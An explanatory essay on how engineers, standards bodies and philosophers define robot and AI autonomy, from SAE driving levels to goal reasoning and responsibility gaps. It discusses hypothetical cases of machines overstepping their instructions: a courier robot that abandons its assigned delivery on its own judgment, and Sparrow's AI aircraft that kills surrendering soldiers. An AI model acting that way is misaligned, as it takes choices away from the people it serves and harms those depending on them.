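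At Level 0 the person does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must still watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, but a person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

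Levels 1 to 4 all come with an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers built the system, which can include limits on roads, weather, speeds and times of day. Level 5 has no such restriction and covers any road and conditions that a competent human driver could manage. The size of the domain doesn't determine the level, so a shuttle that circles a university campus at walking pace in daylight and a taxi that covers a whole city at night can both be Level 4. People set the domain in advance, as they do the forbidden areas on a hospital courier's map.

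A car's level depends on which feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and Level 1 in town, much as Perseverance changes drive modes. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the driver. SAE International gives the example of someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that manages speed. That person still has the role of driver, and the car is still at Level 1.

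Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, even though it can stop the car before the driver has noticed a pedestrian, without anyone's approval at the time. The standard leaves it out because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. A Level 0 car can therefore act on its own when someone's life is at stake. The levels describe how people and software share the continuing job of driving, not how much the software does on its own authority.

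Some human help doesn't affect a car's level. Brooke and Visnic report in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* that the 2021 revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. A Level 4 car remains at Level 4 when it receives remote assistance, meaning advice from a distant person while the car drives itself.

### Assigning a level

In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers set out a procedure for finding a robot's level of autonomy. The designer first considers the task and its surroundings, including how serious a mistake would be. The designer then decides which parts of the task's sensing, planning and acting the robot should do, and to what extent. These decisions place the robot on a ten-step scale from manual control to full autonomy. Finally, the designer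 considers how that level would affect the people involved, for example their trust and workload, and can revise it.

With the fixed-route courier, people plan, the robot acts, and both monitor the surroundings. Beer and her co-authors call this batch processing, the fourth of their ten levels. The rerouting courier receives a goal from a pharmacist and does its own sensing, planning and acting, so it fits executive control, the eighth level.

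The procedure is clear, but the result depends on how the designer describes the task. Perseverance's task can correctly be described as reaching the next waypoint or as exploring Jezero Crater. The rover ranks high under the first description because AutoNav does nearly everything, and much lower under the second because people do most of the planning.

### Rating each function separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the most influential refinement of Sheridan's scale. It divides a job into four functions and gives each its own level of automation. For a courier robot, gathering information means scanning the corridor, analysis means estimating whether there is room to pass, decision selection means picking a route, and action means turning the wheels. The model is meant to help designers choose which functions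 to automate and how far. Under the model, they first consider how the automation would affect the people working with it, because it changes what those people do as well as replacing some of it. They then consider its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

Perseverance's drive modes show why the separation is useful. In UNGUARDED mode with mapping switched on, the rover still follows the path from Earth, whereas in AVOID_ALL mode it chooses its own. NASA doesn't publish scores for these modes, but rough ones on the ten-level scale follow from what the rover does in each:

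| | UNGUARDED with mapping | AVOID_ALL |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drive, as one number | 7 | 7 |
| Gathering information | 7 | 7 |
| Analysis | 7 | 7 |
| Decision selection (the path) | 1 | 7 |
| Action | 7 | 7 |

Both modes get a 7 when judged by human involvement during the drive, because nobody intervenes and the rover reports afterwards. The number doesn't show that people chose the path in one mode and AutoNav chose it in the other. If the rover scraped its underside on a rock, investigators would start with the human planners in the first mode, but with AutoNav's clearance check and the engineers who set its limits in the second.

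Averaging the scores for the four functions doesn't solve the problem. The first mode averages 5.5, but so would a robot that scored 5, 5, 6 and 6 because it sought approval or allowed a veto at every stage. An operator could stop that robot before each step, whereas an operator on Earth can't intervene while a rover is driving.

The four functions also omit setting the goal. AEGIS picks rocks for scientists to study and AutoNav picks paths between rocks, and both would score high on decision selection. A reader couldn't tell from the scores that, of the two, only AEGIS influences what the mission investigates.

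Some specialists doubt that the model predicts much about real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators run complex systems, agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what such operators do. Sheridan himself later wrote, in a piece for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, that no single model covers the supervision of automation. He divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

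### E1 to E4

The European space standard comes closest to separating the three kinds of behaviour that the couriers illustrate. It has four levels for how a spacecraft carries out its normal mission, and two separate levels, D1 and D2, for how much data it can store on board.

At E1, controllers on the ground run the craft in real time, with limited functions on board for safety. At E2, the craft stores commands its controllers send and carries them out on schedule. At E3, it adapts by running stored procedures in response to events. At E4, it can replan its mission to reach a goal.

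E2 matches the plan-following robot almost exactly. At this level the plan must come from the ground, whether a person or Claude drafted it. ECSS treats fault handling separately from these four levels, so an E2 craft can detect a failure and put itself into a safe state without moving up to E3, just as a plan-following courier can halt at a linen trolley.

The match between E3 and risk assessment during execution is looser. Suppose a craft has a stored rule to switch off its camera whenever the battery falls below 30 per cent. This event-based response belongs at E3, but the craft doesn't estimate how likely or how bad a failure would be. People made that estimate when they chose 30 per cent. The same is true of fault monitors, which under the standard must not react to a single reading. Engineers have to set the limits so that false alarms are rare but the mission stays safe, so they weigh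 one risk against the other well before any fault occurs.

The comparison with an independent decision fails at E4, the highest level, because E4 means only that a craft can replan towards a goal, whoever set it. Perseverance is a NASA mission and the European standard doesn't govern it, but its On Board Planner fits the description of E4 well, even though every request it schedules comes from people. A craft that invented its own investigations would also be classed as E4.

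People also keep control of a craft at a high level of autonomy. ECSS requires that controllers on the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually and see the values it uses, such as the thresholds that trigger a response. In normal operation, a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it on again. These requirements apply to an E4 craft as much as to an E2 craft, although a long radio delay limits how quickly controllers can use these controls.

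### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operators work together. The division of work also changes during a mission. A drone might fly to an area by itself, search it with an operator's help and need a person's approval for anything further, so no single level describes the whole flight. The board wanted designers to state which functions and responsibilities belong to people and which to the machine in each phase.

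That report prompted Bradshaw and colleagues to write their article on the seven myths. Two are that autonomy has a single dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. Another is that autonomy is a "widget", a component that engineers can simply add to a machine. Their distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness shows the problem with a single dimension, because a capable rover under close control and an incompetent robot left to act freely might both land in the middle of the scale.

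Even supporters of the sliding scale find autonomy in many parts of one machine. Baker and colleagues recommend building it into every subsystem of a spacecraft. In one example, a motor turns the solar panels to wherever they produce the most current. When the craft passes into Earth's shadow, this is futile, so a second layer of software locks the panels in place until sunlight returns. A higher layer can postpone the locking if it would interrupt the craft's main work. Each layer is partly independent of people and partly independent of the layers above it, and it isn't obvious how to add these up. Their scale also differs slightly from Sheridan's, which runs from a person's authority to the computer's. Theirs runs from dependence on a machine's design and built-in knowledge to independence from them.

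Kim and colleagues go further and distinguish six forms of autonomy:

- Operational autonomy is the absence of a human operator's involvement while the robot runs.
- Intentional autonomy is the robot's own goal-directed involvement.
- Shared autonomy requires both the person and the robot to play such a part.
- Non-deterministic autonomy concerns how much people settled before the robot started.
- Cognitive autonomy shows in abilities such as moral judgement.
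- Physical autonomy shows in what the robot can do with its body.

They mainly object to the assumption that human and robot involvement must add up to a fixed total, so that a person who does 90 per cent of the work leaves 10 per cent for the robot. They plot the two on separate axes instead. When a robot is under remote control, its operator is heavily involved and the robot contributes little. With a swarm of drones, both human and robot involvement can be high. On the usual scale, a robot that wanders aimlessly would count as highly autonomous because it needs no operator, even though it pursues no goal.

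Confusing the forms can also make research findings look contradictory. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. Both findings could be right, because the first study appears to have measured how little humans intervened, and the second how clever the robot seemed.

Only 18 of the 235 papers in the review that gave a definition used the non-deterministic form, which bears most directly on whether a robot's choice was fixed in advance. Only three used the intentional form, which bears most directly on whether the robot acts towards a goal. These counts are less reliable than the review's distinctions, because a single researcher classified most of the papers, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

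### What a simple grade is good for

Defenders of levels can reply that a car buyer needs a short answer and won't read a 41-page standard, let alone a table of functions for every subsystem. Advertising doesn't reliably provide that answer. Heavy Duty Trucking's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* points out that companies apply "autonomous" and "self-driving" both to vehicles that can only hold their lane and speed and to vehicles that can do all the driving.

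SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) presents the chart as a clearer version of the levels for consumers. The chart uses blue and green to separate features that require human supervision from those that don't. The standard later adopted wording that makes a similar distinction. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) explains that Levels 1 and 2 are now "driver support systems" while Levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving systems". When the chart came out, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation was using the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles.

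This is a good defence of grades that answer one practical question, such as whether a driver has to watch the road. A driver who gets that wrong may die. Problems arise when people use the same grade to answer a different question, such as who chose the route or whether the software could have refused the trip. A hospital that buys courier robots needs to know both whether staff can leave them unattended and whether the robots can change their destination, so it could reasonably ask for two grades.

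Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make a similar separation for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer. They treat agency and autonomy as two things that developers can set independently. Agency is the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and act on it, and it depends partly on the tools an agent has. Autonomy is how far an agent's designers let it operate without the user. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. One with a web browser and many other tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

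Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, they give the same agent the same request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, and change only what the user may do. As an operator, the user plans the research and asks the agent for help. As a collaborator, the user can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any time. As a consultant, the user can comment on the plan and request changes but may have no way to take over.

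They suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating how an agent behaves. A certificate would give buyers and regulators the simple grade they want, but only for one of the two settings. The fixed-route courier, which runs all night with nobody watching, would get a high grade. The task-changing courier can do far more, but it would get a lower grade if the hospital made it ask a nurse before each change of destination.

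## The view that independence means setting one's own goals

Some engineers and many philosophers would say that a robot makes an independent decision only if it sets its own goal. On this view, the rerouting courier doesn't decide independently when it picks a quieter corridor, even though nobody steers it or checks its choice. A pharmacist decided that Ward 6 should have its antibiotics, and the robot only worked out how to get them there. Of the three couriers, only the one that abandons Ward 6 for the operating theatre might qualify.

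This view is hard to reconcile with a sliding scale of human involvement. A spacecraft that can work alone for thirty days instead of ten needs less human involvement, but it is no closer to setting its own goals.

### Two standards that restrict the word

*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an autonomous system as one capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. An automated system only has to function without human intervention under specified conditions. The standard defines a robot as a kind of "automation system", so a robot is automated by default and is autonomous only if it can also change its own domain of use or goal.

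The rerouting courier can't change its destination, so under this definition it is merely automated. It is autonomous under ISO's separate robotics vocabulary, which doesn't require a robot to choose its goal. A supplier's promise that a robot is "autonomous in ISO's sense" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the ISO document.

The ISO/IEC wording leaves some odd cases. A courier robot designed for indoor use might start crossing the car park to reach another building, while still delivering only what staff give it. It would have changed its domain of use but not its goal, and that seems to be enough to count as autonomous because the definition joins the two with "or".

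Oversight is a bigger difficulty for this definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) groups it with those that equate autonomy with the absence of human oversight. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German research institute, takes it to be about who picks the goal. The wording covers both. Suppose the task-changing courier diverts itself to the theatre while a nurse watches on a screen, ready to overrule it. Taken literally, the definition fits the robot while she is at lunch but not while she is watching, although the software is the same.

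ISO/IEC contrasts autonomy with heteronomy, which means operating under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. This definition seems to make the watched courier heteronomous. But the draft of ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023) describes heteronomous systems as ranging from direct control to no external control at all, which makes the boundary between the two categories harder to find.

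For cars, SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" in J3016, its standard on driving automation. Robotics researchers had long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Other people then stretched it to cover everything a driving system does, until it meant much the same as "automated". Some now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. SAE International also objects that the word hides a car's dependence on outside sources for important data. It would rather call such a car "cooperative".

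SAE International's remaining objection comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. It argues that even the most advanced driving systems "are not 'self-governing'" because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. In a 2022 interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, a magazine SAE publishes, one of the people behind the standard compared driving systems to windscreen wipers, which keep going without further help once someone switches them on. The comparison is deliberately exaggerated to show that a car does not set its own goals.

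The remark about algorithms is the weaker half of this argument. Every robot runs on algorithms, including the courier that heads for the theatre, so if running on algorithms rules out self-governance, no software could qualify, whatever goals it formed. The remark about obeying commands is more useful, because a robot could in principle stop obeying them.

SAE International describes a case that tests this view. It divides driving into operational effort, such as small corrections to the steering, tactical effort, such as changing lanes, and strategic effort, which includes deciding whether, when and where to go. Its levels cover only the first two. In a fleet of driverless taxis, however, software may also choose the timing, the route and even the destination. An empty taxi might send itself to the railway station before the evening trains arrive. According to SAE International, the taxi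 would still be serving purposes that a dispatcher defined. By that reasoning, choosing a destination doesn't count as choosing a goal if the choice serves somebody's larger purpose.

### Autonomy over means and over motives

Researchers who study software agents were arguing about this view well before driverless taxis existed. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguished executive autonomy, which is freedom over how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. Castelfranchi's later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), called motivational autonomy the complete or true form.

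He also insists that autonomy is relational, so it makes no sense to call a robot autonomous without saying from whom and for what. The rerouting courier has executive autonomy from the hospital's staff in choosing its route, but none from the engineers who marked the forbidden areas on its map, and it has no motivational autonomy from anyone.

An agent can have its own goals and still take orders. In Castelfranchi's account, an agent can adopt a goal from someone else, provided that it could have refused and has some motive for agreeing. A hospital porter who moves trolleys on a supervisor's instructions has adopted the supervisor's goal, perhaps for the wages, and could quit. Castelfranchi calls a goal imposed when a designer writes it into a machine that has no choice about it. The porter and the courier robot might follow the same instruction, but only the porter would have motivational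 autonomy.

Luck and d'Inverno turned a similar idea into a formal definition in *Agency and Autonomy* (1995), which sets out three tiers. Objects are at the bottom, agents are objects with goals, and autonomous agents are agents with motivations. In a later chapter with Steve Munroe, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, they use the example of a bank robber to distinguish motivations from goals. Greed is a motivation because it doesn't specify any state of affairs to bring about, but it may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

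On this view, motivations are needed to stop a regress. The courier gets its goal from the fleet software, which got it from the pharmacist. If she too had only goals that others had given her, we would have to keep looking for where the goal came from. The chain ends with someone who generates a goal from a motivation, such as a doctor who wants a patient to recover. Autonomy is therefore all or nothing, since an agent either can generate its own goals or can't. The chapter sets aside the possibility that generating goals comes in degrees, and accepts independence from others as a practical approximation that engineers can measure.

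A machine can meet this definition with quite simple motivations. One example is hunger, which grows stronger the longer an agent goes without food. The chapter also cites a proposal for robots with "desires" to save energy and keep their batteries charged. The battery threshold that sends HOSBOT to its charger is probably too crude to count as a motivation. But if engineers replaced it with an urge to recharge that grew steadily and competed with an urge to deliver on time, the robot would be generating goals from motivations, even though engineers had installed both. Luck and his co-authors regard motivations as innate, and a robot's innate motivations come from its designers.

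### The philosophers' stricter sense

Philosophers usually ask for more than this. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces their objection to the Greek roots of "autonomy" and "automaton". "Autonomy" combines *auto*, self, with *nomos*, law, whereas she links "automaton" to movement. An autonomous being sets the rules that govern its actions, while an automaton moves by itself according to a program that came from outside. Philosophers such as Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel have criticised engineers for blurring the two.

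As Spiegel describes the philosophical tradition, an autonomous agent must also deliberate about its goals and evaluate them. The task-changing courier might not meet this condition. It produced a new goal after a message about heavy bleeding, but may have had no way to consider whether that goal was a good one. A related account, which *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) calls procedural autonomy, requires acting on a desire that one wants to have. A smoker who lights up while wishing he had no craving acts on his own desire but isn't autonomous in this sense. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a courier robot.

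Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, conclude that current AI systems lack genuine autonomy, partly because they operate strictly within objectives that people programmed. Spiegel thinks we have to treat the boundary between autonomy and automatism as fluid, because a learning system works much more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does. The boundary matters more to philosophers than to engineers, because many philosophers tie autonomy to moral responsibility.

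### The argument and its weak point

The standards, the agent theorists and the philosophers differ over what it takes to have a goal of one's own, but the case against today's robots has the same structure in each version:

1. A robot decides independently only if it sets the goal that its choice serves.
2. Robots now in use choose only the means to goals that people set.
3. Therefore, robots now in use don't decide independently.

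The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

A program can choose its goals by calculation, just as it can choose its means. The rerouting courier chooses between a corridor and a detour by doing a sum, and the answer depends on the pharmacist's goal and the engineer's weight for risk. The robot with competing urges picks its goal by doing a sum too. Premise 1 looks plausible because choosing means can be mere calculation, but if that stops the courier's choice of route from counting as independent, it also rules out the other robot's choice of goal.

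People also decide on means all the time. A patient wants a tumour removed, and the surgeon decides where to cut. A defender of premise 1 can use Castelfranchi's idea of adoption to reply that the surgeon could have declined the operation, so the goal became hers when she accepted it. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover an army surgeon under orders who has no right to refuse a case. She, not her commanding officer, still decides where to cut.

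Vague instructions are a problem for premise 2. Suppose a nurse tells a courier robot to keep Ward 6 stocked, and it has time for one more trip before the pharmacy closes. The ward will almost certainly run short of saline overnight, which would be a nuisance. There is also a small chance that it will run out of a rare antibiotic, which could be disastrous. The robot has to make fetching one or the other its next goal, and the nurse's instruction fits both. Its engineers may have fixed the choice in advance by giving it a rule for weighing nuisance against disaster, but if they didn't, no person has made that choice. This problem arises constantly with learned models that break a worded instruction into steps.

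van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, treat such cases as a distinct level of autonomy. At the lower level, a robot finds the best strategy for an assigned task. At the next, it generates subgoals, practises the skills they require and combines those skills to solve the task. People still set the final task, and the robot relies on general heuristics that they supplied. But the heuristics leave open which subgoals it will choose, so van Lier and colleagues describe it as having "decisional and not merely behavioral autonomy".

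A subgoal is still only a means. The robot fetches the antibiotic to keep the ward stocked, and wouldn't fetch it if the ward were already full. But keeping the ward stocked is itself a means to treating patients. If choosing a means doesn't count as setting a goal, then the nurse didn't set one either, and neither do most people at work.

The argument therefore depends on using "goal" in two senses. If the word includes subgoals, premise 2 is false of any robot that has to interpret a vague instruction. If it means only final ends, premise 2 is true of robots now in use, but premise 1 would implausibly imply that the nurse, the surgeon and most other employees rarely decide anything independently. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that robots now in use don't govern themselves in the philosophers' sense, but it doesn't show that people made all of the robots' choices for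 them.

### Robots that form new goals

Some researchers deliberately design software to form goals, an approach they call goal reasoning. Such a system compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a new goal and ranks it against its existing goals.

A courier robot carrying refrigerated antibiotics could work this way. It expects its cold compartment to stay at 5°C, but the thermometer reads 9°C. The robot considers three explanations: a faulty thermometer, an open lid and a broken cooling unit. A second thermometer also reads 9°C, and a sensor shows that the lid is shut, so the robot concludes that the cooling unit is broken. It then forms the goal of getting the antibiotics into a working fridge.

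To rank this against the delivery to Ward 6, the robot needs a common measure. Say the delivery has a priority of 5, and protecting the cargo has a priority of 2 for every degree above 5°C. At 9°C, protecting the cargo scores 8, so the robot pauses the delivery and diverts to the nearest fridge. At 7°C it scores only 4, so the robot continues the delivery. The two priorities are equal at 7.5°C. An engineer chose these numbers, as with the weight for risk in the earlier detour, but here they determine the robot's goal as well as its route.

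Whether the robot has set its own goal depends partly on how general its rules are. If an engineer wrote "when the cooling unit fails, find a fridge", the robot is applying a rule made for this situation. If the engineer wrote only "protect the cargo" and the robot worked out the rest, the engineer supplied the concern behind the goal of finding a fridge, but not the goal itself. Luck and d'Inverno could call that concern a motivation. Critics who want robots to choose their final ends would not be satisfied, because the engineer chose the concern.

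NASA used a simpler system of this kind in orbit. For more than a decade, until the mission ended in 2017, software on its Earth Observing-1 satellite searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When it found one, it could replace something less important on its schedule with a follow-up picture. Nobody on Earth had requested that picture. But scientists had chosen beforehand the kinds of event the software recognised, and it didn't have to explain a surprise as the courier did. The satellite therefore raises the same question as AEGIS on Perseverance.

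Robots with much broader freedom to form goals are mostly confined to research. The most ambitious designs that van Lier and colleagues describe, called open-ended learning systems, have no task except to keep learning. They generate signals of novelty, surprise or improvement and use these to discover new goals. Van Lier and colleagues consider this much autonomy far from what applied robotics needs, because most robots have a specific purpose. They think the same techniques are more practical for robots that people have given a task but that must learn skills their designers didn't anticipate.

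Even an open-ended learner has a task that people assigned it, which is to learn as much as possible. Van Lier and colleagues call this a meta-task. They regard setting final goals as a characteristic of human autonomy, so they leave it out of their discussion.

### Deciding within an assigned task

Many roboticists never accepted that autonomy requires a robot to set its own goals. Van Lier and colleagues define autonomous robots as embodied systems with some capability "to make and act on independent decisions" as they interact with their environment. Under this definition, a robot with an assigned task can be autonomous. They contrast such a robot with a driverless underground train, which carries out a predetermined sequence of actions.

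Other definitions go further and include an assigned task. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls an agent autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into a successful series of actions without the user's help. At the paper's highest level, the user only specifies the task. bidt quotes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology definition in which an unmanned system achieves goals assigned by its human operators or another system. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI, a person may still enter the destination of a car that acts "fully autonomously".

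A practical argument supports these definitions. bidt points out that autonomous systems do complex work for which nobody can program a response to every situation, so even their developers can't always predict what they will do. This can be true even when a system's goal is fixed. A robot courier that always goes where it is sent can still knock over a patient in a corridor that nobody expected it to use. Van Lier and colleagues likewise warn that a robot may carry out a delegated task in a harmful way, even if it doesn't select its own objectives. If the purpose of calling a choice independent is to draw attention to choices that no person has checked, a definition that leaves out choices of means will miss most of them.

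Defenders of the stricter view can fairly reply that a fixed goal limits how far a robot can surprise anyone. The rerouting courier may take an unexpected corridor, but it is still taking the antibiotics to Ward 6, while the task-changing courier may not deliver them. This limit weakens as instructions become vaguer, since almost any trip could count as part of "helping the hospital".

Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, suggest calling a robot "autonomous" if it can decide how to accomplish its tasks without outside intervention, and "independent" only if it makes all its decisions without any human intervention. This distinction would prevent some misunderstandings, but the second definition is so strict that even the task-changing courier would not count as independent, because it began its day with an order from a pharmacist.

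For the robots and programs discussed so far, the two main definitions give these results:

| System | Can it change its own goal? | Does it decide within its task? |
|---|---|---|
| Qingdao infusion robots | No | Very little, because they follow preset routes |
| HOSBOT | No, staff enter its missions | Yes, about its path |
| Level 4 taxi | No, if a dispatcher's purposes count as the goal | Yes, about manoeuvres and sometimes the destination |
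| AutoNav on Perseverance | No | Yes, about the path between waypoints |
| AEGIS on Perseverance | Only if picking a rock counts as setting a goal | Yes, about which rock to study |
| Earth Observing-1 | Only if adding a picture counts as setting a goal | Yes, about follow-up pictures |
| Task-changing courier (imagined) | Yes, if no rule settled the choice | Yes |

Some answers in the last column are open to dispute. Van Lier and colleagues class a machine as automated if it always follows prescriptive rules, and they closely associate independent decisions with learning. AutoNav follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, so they could reasonably call it a sophisticated automated system, even though it picks routes that no person has seen. *What is an intelligent system?* offers a definition that might include even the Qingdao robots, which take a destination from a screen and complete the delivery.

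Under the ISO/IEC definition, almost nothing in the table is clearly autonomous. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully tell a hospital that its courier robot isn't autonomous, even though the robot chooses its own route. A manufacturer using the other definition could call the same robot autonomous, and a patient might then think it can abandon a delivery. The hospital would learn more by asking which instructions the robot can reinterpret, postpone or drop, and whether anyone is told before the medicine is late.

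## Who answers when a robot causes harm

Suppose the task-changing courier goes to the operating theatre, the antibiotics reach Ward 6 four hours late, and a patient there dies of an infection. The pharmacist sent the robot to the right ward, the nurses didn't know it had turned round, and its engineers never wrote a rule for it to abandon a delivery. Each of them can truthfully say that they didn't choose to divert the robot.

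This looks like a responsibility gap, a situation in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. Both discuss whom we should hold responsible, while psychologists have studied whom people actually blame. The answers could differ if, for example, most people wrongly blamed the nurses.

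### The argument for a gap

In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. When a machine learns from experience or makes its own choices, nobody has that control or foresight.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm that results.

Matthias starts with ordinary objects, such as a candle. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn from instructions, whether written or commonly understood, how an object should behave, and they accept responsibility for it by using it.

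He then imagines a technician on Earth steering a Mars rover by remote control. Because of a sandstorm and the radio delay, the rover falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame, so society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents. In a second version, the rover steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a patch of ground, it stores a picture and a note of how hard the crossing was, then uses these to judge similar ground later. This rover also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover was relying on experience it had gathered on Mars.

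Mistakes are unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error. Matthias gives the example of a group of lifts in an office tower. If the 34th floor hosts a conference for a week, the software should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, then stop when the conference ends. It can only learn this by trying things, some of which will be wrong. An executive might wait half an hour for a lift and miss an important meeting, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. Matthias thinks we can't do without such machines, because many useful tasks are too complex for a fixed program.

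In Sparrow's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and the AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the military about the machine's limits, and if it learns, they can't predict all its choices. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft on its mission, but her orders didn't determine its target. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow argues that it makes sense to blame something only if it makes sense to punish it, and that nothing we did to a machine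 would count as punishment unless it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does.

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

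Few philosophers want to fill the gap by blaming the machine. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says that autonomy alone doesn't make a machine responsible. The machine would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she doesn't believe that current systems do.

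### Which robots the argument applies to

The argument is weak for plan-following robots, because people can both control them and foresee what they will do. If a fixed-route courier hits a patient, investigators can ask who drew the route, who approved it and who last checked the sensor that should have stopped the robot. Sparrow himself excludes "fire and forget" weapons, which steer themselves towards a target to a limited extent. He thinks they raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Matthias likewise holds that when a programmer writes software line by line, the programmer is responsible for any error.

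Sometimes nobody is to blame for harm caused by a plan-following robot, for example when a floor that looked sound gives way beneath it. This is an ordinary accident, like the technician's in the sandstorm, and has nothing to do with the robot's autonomy.

Using a learned model to write the plan makes little difference to who answers for harm, provided that someone can check the plan. If JPL's engineers had missed a dangerous waypoint in Claude's draft, we could ask whether they were careless or whether their managers had given them too little time.

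Who answers for a robot that assesses risk as it goes depends largely on whether it learns in use. AutoNav picks paths that nobody has seen, but it applies fixed rules within limits that engineers chose. By Matthias's standard, the engineers control it even though they can't predict each path. His imaginary rover does much the same job, but it falls into the responsibility gap because its rules change on Mars, with no one there to check them.

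Matthias's version of the argument therefore doesn't require a robot to choose its own goal. Sparrow's comes closer to requiring this, because the weapons he describes have something like desires and values, and he says that we can't hold others responsible for actions that stem from an agent's own ends. Of the three couriers, only the task-changing one might resemble these weapons. The argument deserves to be taken seriously for robots that keep learning after delivery or make independent decisions, but most of the robots described so far do neither.

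### Robots as collaborators

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) accepts that robots act but denies that they act on their own. A driverless car pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. It can't discuss its reasons or defend them against criticism, and Nyholm compares it to a small child.

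Nyholm thinks that robots are like a child raking leaves for a parent, because people set their goals and supervise them. A parent who tells a child to rake leaves and makes sure it is done properly is collaborating with the child, even if the child does most of the work. By contrast, a child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we would hold the adult responsible.

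Two crashes in 2016 illustrate how responsibility can fall on different people. When one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to improve the software. A few months later, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds it reasonable to hold the human supervisor responsible in a case like Tesla's, as he describes it, and the engineers responsible in a case like Google's.

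To find the responsible people, he suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and job roles matter too. For the late antibiotics, these questions lead to the managers who run the courier service and the manufacturer that can change the software, as well as the nurses. At least one of them probably bears some responsibility.

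But the bank robbery is a flawed comparison, because the adult wanted the robbery, whereas nobody at the hospital wanted the antibiotics to be late. Someone who sets a robot's goal is responsible for that goal, but isn't necessarily to blame for unforeseen harm the robot causes while pursuing it. Supervision can also mean very different things. An engineer who updates the software after a crash is supervising the product, but couldn't have prevented that crash. Nyholm discusses an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that accidents will be too rare for us to expect the person in the car to stay alert enough to prevent them.

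Nyholm concedes that real gaps in responsibility could open if people lost control of their robots. He also leaves open which of several people is most responsible, which he calls a very difficult question. His reply shows that we shouldn't treat a robot as a stranger who wandered into the hospital, but it is less successful at showing that any particular person deserves blame.

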